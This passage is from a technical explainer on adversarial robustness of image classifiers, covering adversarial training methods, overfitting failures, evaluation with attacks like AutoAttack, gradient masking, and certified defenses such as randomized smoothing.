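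One compromise lets an image exceed its own limit but penalizes the excess. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, analyze penalties that are zero up to a distance δ and rise beyond it. The attacker then leaves the usual ball only when an especially damaging image lies just outside it. They prove that the lowest worst-case loss achievable on a large enough training sample is probably close to the lowest achievable on the whole population, but they report no image experiments of their own.

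The "attacker" can also be read as a change in the data. Sinha and colleagues give such shifts as one motive for their work, and Bai and colleagues link the budget to Knightian uncertainty, which here means doubt about whether the dataset describes reality well enough. An average budget makes more sense in this case, since a new scanner or clinic may alter some images much more than others.

Because labels can't change, every distribution in the ball has the same share of each category, so the budget doesn't cover a hospital where the disease is more common. Sampling error is also a problem. In the general bound that Bai and colleagues use, the distance between a sample of N images and the true distribution shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/n), where n is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072, so halving the bound would take 2³⁰⁷² times as many images. Tighter bounds exist under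 stronger assumptions.

The experiments with Brenier maps directly test the data-shift interpretation, with mixed results. On the most severe corruptions, both new methods beat ordinary training by more than 5 points. But on newly collected photographs, a more natural kind of shift, ordinary training beat every robust method, by at least 4.5 points on CIFAR-10.1 and at least 3 points on CIFAR-10.2.

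## How does training on attacked images make a classifier robust?

In adversarial training, the developer generates new attacks on the training images as the network learns, because changes that fooled it early on may not fool it later. The goal, from the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, is to minimize the worst-case loss ρ(θ), which is the average, over all images, of the highest loss that an allowed change can cause. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69, so if the highest loss for an image is below that, no allowed change can make the network misclassify it. In practice, training uses the highest loss that PGD finds, which is only an estimate of the true maximum, so a value below 0.69 does not guarantee that every attack will fail.

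### What changes inside the model

The worst attack on a linear model lowers the correct category's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training of such a model is therefore ordinary training with that amount subtracted from every score, which favors a few large weights over many small ones. In the earlier example, a linear model had small weights on all 50,176 pixels, and an attack of one gray level lowered its score from +1 to −0.97. If the model instead gets +1 from 1,000 pixels with weights of size 0.05, the same attack lowers the score only to +0.80.

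Mądry and colleagues found something similar in a deep network trained on MNIST digits attacked with a budget of 0.3. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer had any nonzero weights, and each of those had just one. Such a filter computes max(0, ax − b) for a pixel value x and constants a and b, so it outputs 0 for every pixel below a threshold. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.5, brightening a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 leaves the output at 0.

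The researchers then tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training. PGD fooled the resulting models on every test image, so the thresholds can't be the whole explanation.

### The training loop

For an L-infinity budget, training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run K steps of PGD on each image from a random start. Call the resulting change δ*.
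3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Update the weights: θ ← θ − η · average of ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y), where η is the learning rate.
5. Discard the attacked images and move on to the next batch.

An epoch is one pass through all the training images, and training usually takes dozens or hundreds of epochs. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per batch, since each image gets a new random start in the next epoch.

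### Danskin's theorem

Step 4 treats δ* as a constant, although the worst-case change depends on the weights. After the update, the attacker can choose a different change, which might cancel the improvement. Danskin's theorem, an optimization result from the 1960s, gives conditions under which small steps still reduce the worst-case loss.

Suppose the loss is L(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2, with a single weight θ and δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0.6 the attacker's best choice is δ = 0.6, which gives a loss of 0.18. The gradient with respect to θ is then 0.6, so if δ stayed fixed, lowering θ to 0.5 would reduce the loss by 0.06, to 0.12. The attacker then switches to δ = 0.5 and raises the loss by 0.005, to 0.125. If the step in θ is a tenth as large, the attacker regains a hundredth as much.

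The theorem requires that the set of allowed changes be closed and bounded, that the loss be differentiable in the weights for every allowed change, and that this gradient vary continuously with both the weights and the change. If exactly one change attains the maximum, the gradient of the worst-case loss is then the ordinary gradient at that change:

∇ρ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

If several changes tie, the worst-case loss rises or falls in a given direction at the largest of the rates for the tied changes.

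Real networks don't meet these conditions. Common components such as ReLU have kinks where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues consider this harmless because training should almost never land exactly on a kink. PGD may also miss the highest peak. They reply that the theorem still applies within a smaller region where the peak it finds is the highest, so the update at least lowers the loss for that adversarial example. This doesn't guarantee that the loss falls elsewhere in the budget. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poor solution to the inner problem can give a misleading update, and that developers usually stop the attack early.

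Ties between worst-case changes cause a subtler problem. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that the gradient at any worst-case change gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that the corollary is false. *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning* (Cevher) gives a counterexample in which the loss is θδ, where θ is the model's parameter and δ is the attacker's change, between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is then |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of zero. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and the update lowers θ, for example to −0.1. The attacker can then choose δ = −1, which raises the loss to 0.1, and a step of any other size would also raise the worst-case loss above zero.

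Near-ties seem to be common. In Cevher's experiments, attacks from different starting points ended far apart but with similar losses, as Mądry and colleagues had also found. Latorre and colleagues proposed an update based on the correct reading of the theorem. On CIFAR-10, it increased robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable. But PGD training worked better for networks that use ReLU and batch normalization, two standard components, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

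Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that training which alternates between finding the best attack on a classifier and the best classifier against that attack may never converge, even when the classifier is linear. The case for adversarial training therefore rests mainly on experiments.

### The first results

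In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had 98.8% clean accuracy and kept 89.3% under their strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, they compared three kinds of training on two networks, the second with layers ten times as wide:

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Narrow, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
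| Narrow, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised the wide network's robust accuracy from almost nothing to 45.8% but lowered its clean accuracy by about 8 points. The narrow network's clean accuracy fell by more than 13 points. A robust classifier has to correctly classify every allowed altered version of each image, which requires a more complicated boundary between categories and therefore a larger network. The smallest MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

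The networks trained on FGSM images classified FGSM images better than unaltered ones. This is a sign of label leaking, in which a one-step attack changes images so predictably that the change itself can reveal the correct label. PGD reduced the accuracy of both networks to zero.

### The cost of training

Ordinary training needs one gradient pass per batch. Adversarial training with K attack steps needs K + 1 passes, one for each step and one to update the weights. Training therefore takes about 8 times as much computation with seven steps, and about 11 times as much with ten.

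Measured training times are close to this. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020) reports that 150 epochs on CIFAR-10 took 1.2 hours with ordinary training, 2.9 hours with a one-step attack and 9.1 hours with a seven-step attack. On about 258,000 larger photographs from ImageNet, the times were 17.7, 39.8 and 127.5 hours.

"Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids the extra passes by using a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the pixels and the weights, then updating both at once. It typically repeats this four or eight times on each batch so that the attack can build up, and reduces the number of epochs by the same factor. The pixel changes carry over from one batch to the next.

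Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that the useful part was simply starting from something other than the original image. They went back to FGSM but gave it a random start, which costs two passes per batch. They also sped up every method with half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, they tested the trained models with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts:

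| Training | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step ε | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step ε | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 1.25ε | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 2ε | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| "Free", 8 repeats per batch | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

"Fast is better than free" describes single-step training as equally effective as PGD training, but its table shows 4.6 points higher robust accuracy for PGD. Single-step training matches the robust accuracy that earlier papers had reported for PGD, with very little compute. General speedups reduced training time more than the switch to a single-step attack did, because the original PGD training code took about 83 hours on the same hardware.

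On MNIST, a slow but exact method could check every change of up to 0.1 per pixel. It proved a robust accuracy of 96.8% for a small network trained on single-step attacks and 96.7% for one trained on PGD attacks. Testing the same networks with PGD attacks had given 97.5% and 97.7%, so these tests overstated robustness by at most one percentage point.

Goodwin and colleagues extended single-step training to L2 budgets by starting from a random point in the L2 ball and stepping along the normalized gradient. Their one-step models beat the seven-step models against small changes but did worse against large ones.

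### Catastrophic overfitting

Two rows of the table show a robust accuracy of zero. In such runs, accuracy under PGD collapses suddenly during training while the model continues to classify FGSM images well, so a developer who tests only with FGSM would not notice. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

The two-pixel example used earlier to compare BIM and PGD shows how this can happen. FGSM jumped to a point where the loss was no higher than at the start, although the loss was much higher at another corner of the budget. A network can learn a loss with this shape by reducing the loss at the one point that FGSM tries and leaving it high elsewhere.

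Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong, Rice and Kolter suggested that it exposes the model to more varied changes, since FGSM from the original image moves nearly every pixel by exactly ε. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tested this by removing the variety from ten-step PGD training. Robust accuracy hardly changed, at 50.6% compared with 50.5%. According to that paper, a random start helps because it reduces the average size of the total change, which makes the linear approximation behind FGSM more accurate. With a step of ε, about half the pixels change by the full ε and the rest by amounts spread between 0 and ε, so the L2 norm of the change is about 18% smaller.

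If this explanation is right, a random start should stop working when the budget is large enough, and the paper found that it does. It also fails in long training runs. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start only delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70.

The simplest remedy for a collapse during FGSM training is to run PGD periodically on a small batch of training images and stop training when accuracy on the attacked images drops. This gave robust accuracies of 38.9% in the run where the attack started from the original image and 40.4% in the run with a step of 2ε. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead switches to PGD training for a few batches whenever a collapse begins. This made FGSM training work even without a random start.

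*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews several other remedies. N-FGSM uses stronger perturbations and omits the projection back into the budget. GradAlign penalizes differences between the gradients at the original and attacked images, which keeps the loss closer to linear. The paper concludes that none of these methods adequately explains the collapse.

### Robust overfitting

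Partway through PGD training, robust accuracy on new images peaks and then declines, even as it continues to rise on the training images. To limit this problem, called robust overfitting, developers attack a set of held-out images every few epochs and keep the weights that classify these attacked images most accurately. When Goodwin and colleagues did this for seven-step training on CIFAR-10, the best weights came after 6.4 of the 9.1 hours.

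Rice and colleagues documented the problem in 2020. On RobustBench, which ranks models by accuracy under AutoAttack, their model has 53.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' method. Early stopping probably explains only part of the gain, because Rice and colleagues' network is also twice as wide.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) links robust overfitting to the min-max problem, in which the attacker maximizes the same loss that training minimizes. That loss is usually cross-entropy, which differs from the error rate. Cevher gives an example with four categories. One change to the image lowers the correct label's probability to 49% and raises a wrong label's to 51%, so the model makes a mistake, with a loss of 0.71. Another change leaves the correct label at 26% and the others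 at 24%, 25% and 25%, so the model is still right, but the loss is 1.35. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy therefore chooses the second change, even though only the first causes an error. To address this, the paper proposes different objectives for the attacker and the model.

### TRADES

TRADES, published in 2019, gives clean accuracy and robustness separate terms in the loss:

loss = CE(f(x), y) + β · max over allowed x′ of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

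The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image x, where f(x) stands for the model's probabilities. The second measures how far an attack can move those probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p · log(p/q) over all categories, where p is a category's probability before the attack and q its probability afterward. This term does not use the correct label y and only penalizes the model for giving nearby images different probabilities. The weight β sets how much consistency counts relative to accuracy.

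Suppose a model correctly gives an X-ray a 0.88 probability of pneumonia, and the worst attack lowers this to 0.60. The first term is 0.13 and the divergence is 0.19. With β = 6, a common choice, the total is 1.28, most of it from the second term. Training on attacked images alone would give a loss of 0.51. The attack on the second term has to start from a slightly altered image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the original image.

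The two terms correspond to two kinds of failure. An image counts against robust accuracy either because the model gets it wrong without an attack, or because the model gets it right but an allowed change can flip the answer. A larger β reduces failures of the second kind, often at the expense of the first. On RobustBench, TRADES has a clean accuracy of 84.9% and a robust accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 87.1% and 44.0% for PGD training on a network of the same size. (The TRADES entry uses a slightly smaller budget, about 7.9/255.)

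### Does robustness have to cost clean accuracy?

Network size is one reason for the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Another is that some patterns help predict the label but are easy for an attacker to reverse, so a robust model has to give them up.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* that training suffers when attacks go too far. PGD keeps raising the loss after the model has misclassified an image, and can push the image deep into the region of another category. The model then has to fit attacked images of one category that lie among ordinary images of another. Zhang and colleagues saw this mixing in the seventh layer of an eight-layer network trained on two CIFAR-10 categories. Their remedy, friendly adversarial training, stops PGD as soon as the model makes a mistake, or a few steps later. Stopping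 early also saves computation, and the attacks grow stronger as the model improves.

They conclude that robustness need not compromise accuracy on ordinary images, but their RobustBench entry doesn't support this. It has a clean accuracy of 84.5% and a robust accuracy of 53.5%, nearly the same as TRADES, while an ordinary network on the same list has a clean accuracy of 94.8%.

Other researchers replace the attack loss with a direct measure of the margin, the distance from an image to the nearest point where the answer changes. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) describes a way to estimate the margin for L-infinity budgets with little computation. It divides the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one by the sum of the absolute values of that gap's gradient. A gap of 2 and a sum of 200 give a margin of 0.01, or about 2.5 gray levels. Training then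 penalizes images with small margins. The paper reports that such methods can offer a better balance than PGD training, though they often require just as much computation.

Adversarial training can even reduce robust accuracy when there is too little data. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, 2023) proves this for a linear model and reports the same effect on standard image datasets. The effect occurs with visible attacks that remove information about the category, such as covering part of an object, so the finding doesn't directly apply to small L-infinity changes.

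### More data and larger networks

The largest gains since 2019 have come from more training images and bigger networks. Some of the added images are real photographs. Others come from generative models, and RobustBench doesn't count these as extra data. The table shows selected RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. All use WideResNets, whose names give the number of layers and a width factor:

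| Training | Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28-10 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| No added images (2020) | 70-16 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Extra photographs (2020) | 70-16 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 1 million generated images (2021) | 70-16 | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| 100 million generated images (2021) | 70-16 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million images from a better generator (2023) | 70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
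| 300 million generated images (2024) | 94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The middle five rows use the same network design, so the differences between them mostly come from the data, although the training recipes also differ. One million generated images gave nearly as much robustness as the extra photographs. Going from 1 million to 100 million added only about 2 points, while a better generator added more than 4 points with half as many images. With the same 100 million generated images, robust accuracy rose with network size, from 58.5% for a small ResNet-18 to 63.4% for a 28-10 network and 66.1% for a 70-16 network.

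These results also weaken the case for an unavoidable conflict between robustness and clean accuracy. The 2024 model's clean accuracy is only about 1 point below the ordinary network's. However, the comparison favors adversarial training, because the ordinary network is much smaller and was trained without generated images. The 2024 model used 6,000 generated images for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

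That model was still in first place in April 2026, but the newest entries on the list dated from 2024, so the list may not include later progress. Even it fails on more than a quarter of these small photographs when an attacker may change each pixel value by 8 gray levels.

ImageNet is harder, and the usual budget there is 4/255. In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter reached 43% robust accuracy at 2/255 and 30% at 4/255, measured with PGD, after 12 hours of single-step training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports about 56% at 4/255 under the stronger AutoAttack for an adversarially trained Swin-B, a transformer network. It also reports about 52% for training without attacked images, which used about 60% of the computation. This method penalizes large gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels of unaltered images, so that small changes to the pixels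 have little effect.

### Robustness to other budgets and other changes

A model that resists attacks within one budget also resists attacks within any smaller budget of the same kind, because the larger budget includes all the smaller changes. This assurance does not extend beyond the training budget. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network fell sharply just above 0.3, the budget used in training.

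Robustness carries over less reliably between norms. On CIFAR-10, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 includes every change with an L2 norm of up to 0.031. The usual L2 budget is 0.5, about 16 times as large, which lets an attacker change one pixel value by 127 gray levels. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) therefore claims only that adversarial training gives robustness in the norm used in training, and considers how to train against several norms at once.

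Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network resisted L2 attacks well, even at a budget of 4.5. But they tested it with PGD, which relies on gradients, and the network's thresholds give many pixels a gradient of zero. PGD may therefore have missed changes that would have fooled the network.

Adversarial training protects better against transfer attacks than against white-box ones. Under a seven-step attack, the wide CIFAR-10 network was 50.0% accurate when the attacker used the network's own gradients and 64.2% accurate when the attacker used a separately trained copy. When the copy had received only ordinary training, the network was 86.0% accurate, close to its accuracy on clean images.

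Adversarial training improves accuracy on naturally corrupted images when averaged over many kinds of corruption, but it can reduce accuracy on some kinds. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report that an ordinary model classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly in heavy artificial fog, while three models trained against L-infinity attacks classified 22.0% to 38.8% correctly.

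## How can one tell a robust model from a weak attack?

When an attack fails, either no allowed change fools the model or the attack missed one that does. A successful attack leaves no such doubt, because anyone with the model can check that the altered image fools it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this an asymmetry, because one working attack refutes a defense, while the defender has to show that no attack can work.

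Testers can narrow the range in which a model's robust accuracy must lie by using stronger attacks, which lower the upper bound, and by proving that no allowed change can alter the model's answer on certain images, which gives a lower bound.

### Gradient masking

BIM and PGD need a gradient that points toward a higher loss. If a developer rounds every pixel to black or white before classification, small changes to most pixels do not affect the output. The gradient is then zero and PGD stays where it started, even if a slightly larger change would flip several pixels and change the predicted class. This problem is called gradient masking. The model looks robust because its gradients give the attack no useful direction, although adversarial examples still exist within the budget.

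Rounding can make a model's gradients unreliable for an attack. Randomness can too, because each gradient then reflects a single random draw. A very long chain of computations can also make the gradient vanish or explode.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses, presented at a leading 2018 conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and attacks adapted to each defense broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two defenses trained the model on attacked images, and their developers' claims held up.

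One of the broken defenses randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers had tested it against attacks that used a small set of fixed patterns, and the model kept 32.8% accuracy. They wrote that testing with many more patterns would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues instead attacked it by averaging over the random patterns, which reduced accuracy to zero.

Developers then began to test their defenses against adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defense. By 2020 nearly all of them did so, compared with about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defenses and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, even though almost all had already gone through adaptive tests. Most of the defended models were no more robust than undefended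 ones.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the defenses' developers had tried. Many developers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Some had left out part of the defense, such as a preprocessing step, when they computed gradients. Tramèr and colleagues conclude only that the tests did not support the developers' claims, not that the ideas behind these defenses are worthless.

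### Signs that an attack is failing

Athalye and colleagues list several results that should make a tester suspicious:

- FGSM fools more images than PGD. Many steps should do at least as much damage as one, so PGD is stuck or, as with the classifiers of cybersecurity data, its steps are too short.
- A black-box or transfer attack beats the white-box attack, although the white-box attacker can do everything the other can. One defense, thermometer encoding, kept 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack but only 67% under adversarial examples made on another model. An adapted attack later cut this to 30%.
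- Accuracy stays above zero at a huge budget. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat gray, so a model can be right on only one category. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other.
- Accuracy stops falling as the budget grows, as it did at 43% for the CIFAR-10 model that Hu and colleagues trained against Wasserstein attacks.
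- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. A tester can check this with 100,000 or more random points inside the budget.

A model can pass all these checks and still have masked gradients, so testers should also add attack steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps. They rejected threat models that limit the attacker's computing time, because taking ten times as long to fool does not make a model more robust.

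### Why one loss function is not enough

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for PGD, can fail because of rounding. Suppose a two-category X-ray model correctly classifies an image with logits of 2 and 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then 0.12, the probability of the wrong category, times the gradient of the gap between the logits. If the developer multiplies all logits by 100, the model's answers stay the same, but that probability drops to about 10⁻⁸⁷. A computer using standard 32-bit numbers rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no gradient to follow.

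Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective. Auto-PGD reduced the model's accuracy to 79.7% with cross-entropy, but to 41.2% with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits.

Cross-entropy can also aim at the wrong target, as in Cevher's example with four categories, where the change with the higher loss left the answer right. Robey and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that cross-entropy acts as an upper bound on the error rate. Pushing it down in training limits the errors, but an attacker pushes it up, and an upper bound can rise without any error occurring. (The theorem of Le and colleagues concerns a separate problem, the ranking of models by worst-case loss.)

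Robey and colleagues instead maximize the margin, which is the wrong category's logit minus the correct one's. Their attack does this separately for each wrong category and keeps the best result. The margin is positive exactly when the model scores the wrong category above the correct one, so a perfect search would find an error whenever one exists. Real searches are imperfect, but 30 steps of this attack came within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 models. Auto-PGD with a similar loss did equally well or slightly better in 30 steps, which suggests the choice of loss matters more than the rest of the method.

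With only two categories, cross-entropy rises whenever the margin does, so maximizing one also maximizes the other. Someone testing a "pneumonia or healthy" classifier therefore needs to worry only about the numerical problem.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that results would not depend on a tester's choice of settings. It runs four attacks:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
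2. Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, for 100 steps against each of the nine most likely wrong categories. This loss divides one gap between logits by another, so multiplying all the logits by a constant has no effect.
3. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which looks for the smallest change that causes an error instead of the highest loss within the budget. It also tries nine wrong categories.
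4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image. It uses no gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 4 out of ten and another fools it on images 4 to 7. Only images 8, 9 and 10 survive both, so robust accuracy is at most 30%. Reporting average accuracy under just one of these attacks would give 60%, because each fools the model on only four images.

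The table shows accuracy on four CIFAR-10 models at a budget of about 8/255:

| Model | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Developers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Model A | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Model B | 92.8% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% | 58.6% |
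| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

The white-box attacks give nearly the same result on the first model, which suggests that its robustness is real. On Model A, a tester who used only the cross-entropy loss would have reported 89.5% robust accuracy for a model with no robustness. The last model sets all but the largest values in each layer to zero, which destroys useful gradients. FAB failed completely on this model, and the black-box attack was the most effective.

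Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. For 48 of them, it found a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. On the remaining model, its result was within 0.03 points of that from PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation.

The standard version of AutoAttack does not work for many diagnostic tasks because they have only two categories. Its DLR loss uses the third-highest logit, and the targeted version of that loss uses the fourth. The difference between the two logits is a natural substitute, because its gradient does not shrink as the model becomes more confident. Defenses that use randomness also need a modified version of AutoAttack, for which Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step.

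Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic test can replace an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defense. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack, a widely used automatic test, as a minimal test for new defenses. It probably gives close to the best available estimate of robustness for an ordinary network trained on attacked images, but a defense with unusual components also needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

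### What the course of an attack reveals

If the average loss is still rising at the last step, the attack needs more steps. If the loss has leveled off, the attack may have found the worst change or may be stuck at a weaker one.

Durgule, who found similar loss curves for two networks of very different robustness, compared three copies of a network with two convolutional layers. One had ordinary training, and the others trained on a mix of clean images and 20-step PGD images with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. PGD with 20 steps and three random starts gave these accuracies on 10,000 test images:

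| Training | Clean | PGD at 0.1 | PGD at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Budget of 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Budget of 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule recorded the curves in a single PGD run on each of 3,000 correctly classified images per model. The two robust models ended with average losses of 0.388 and 0.440, although their robust accuracies were 8.4% and 68.2%.

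However, the comparison mixes two budgets. The loss curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the models' robust accuracies are also close, at 73.0% and 75.3%, so one would expect similar curves. The experiment does show that one can infer little about a larger budget from a curve recorded at a smaller one.

Steady gradients are not a reliable sign of robustness either. Durgule measured how closely the directions of successive gradients matched, on a scale from −1 to 1. At the first step, the more robust model, trained at 0.2, averaged 0.20, while the model trained at 0.1 averaged 0.76.

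Durgule found the number of steps before the first error more informative. The ordinary model usually failed at the first step, the model trained at 0.1 failed at widely varying steps, and the model trained at 0.2 classified many images correctly through all 20 steps. But a model can also go many steps without an error because the attack is stuck, so this measure can't rule out gradient masking.

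### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter the model's prediction on a particular image. The share of test images that are correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so no future attack within that budget can push accuracy on the test set below it. The model may still be robust on an image without a certificate, because the proof method may be too crude to show it.

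Many certificates for L-infinity budgets use interval bounds. If two pixels both have a value of 0.5 and the budget is 0.1, each can range from 0.4 to 0.6, so their difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The method computes such ranges through every layer. If the correct category's lowest possible logit is above the highest possible logit of every other category, no attack within the budget can succeed. In a large network, the ranges usually become too wide to certify the model unless the developer trains it to keep them narrow.

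Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability of the most common answer and p₂ that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer can't change within an L2 distance of

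R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) also gives a simpler, slightly weaker version that replaces p₂ with 1 − p₁, which makes the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁). With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32 if 90% of the noisy copies get the same answer and 0.58 if 99% do.

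A straight boundary between two categories shows where the simpler formula comes from. If the image lies 1.28σ from the boundary, 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, and moving the image 1.28σ onto the boundary ties the vote. With the same 90% share, no other shape of boundary lets a smaller change tie the vote.

More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes the images harder to classify. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several papers that point to an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. Testers estimate p₁ from a sample of noisy copies, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

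Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at an L2 radius of 0.5. Brightening every value of a 224 by 224 color image by one gray level is a change nobody would notice, but its L2 norm is 1.52. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also notes that certified radii are typically smaller than imperceptible changes. It adds that adversarial training still holds up in tests but offers no proof of robustness, and that no current defense combines proof, practical robustness and the ability to scale to large models.

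### Certificates against Wasserstein attacks

Interval bounds fail when the budget limits the Wasserstein distance between two images. An average pixel in a CIFAR-10 image holds about 0.1% of the image's brightness, so a radius of 0.001 is enough to move all of it to a neighboring pixel. The range for each average pixel must therefore include black. The budget is only enough to empty one of them, but the interval method allows every pixel to take any value in its range at the same time, so the bounds must also cover an almost entirely black image. Wong and colleagues concluded that such bounds immediately become useless and that a certificate would require a different approach.

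Levine and Feizi derived a certificate against Wasserstein attacks by representing changes to an image as flows of brightness between neighboring pixels. When the distance between pixels is measured along rows and columns, the Wasserstein distance between two images is the smallest total flow that turns one into the other. A limit on this distance therefore limits the sum of absolute flows, or L1 norm, for which a smoothing certificate already existed.

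Their method, Wasserstein smoothing, adds random noise to the flows instead of the pixels. If at least a share p of the noisy copies get the same answer, the certified radius is

ρ = (σ/4) · ln(p / (1 − p))

With σ = 0.01 and p = 99.5%, ρ is 0.0132. A cruder certificate adds the noise directly to the pixels. Levine and Feizi compared the two on MNIST, where the median radius is the largest one at which at least half of the test images have a certificate for the correct label:

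| Noise (σ) | Accuracy, noise on flows | Median radius | Accuracy, noise on pixels | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.7% | 0.0101 | 98.9% | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 | 97.4% | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 94.0% | 0.0095 | 91.1% | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.2% | 0 | 61.4% | 0 |

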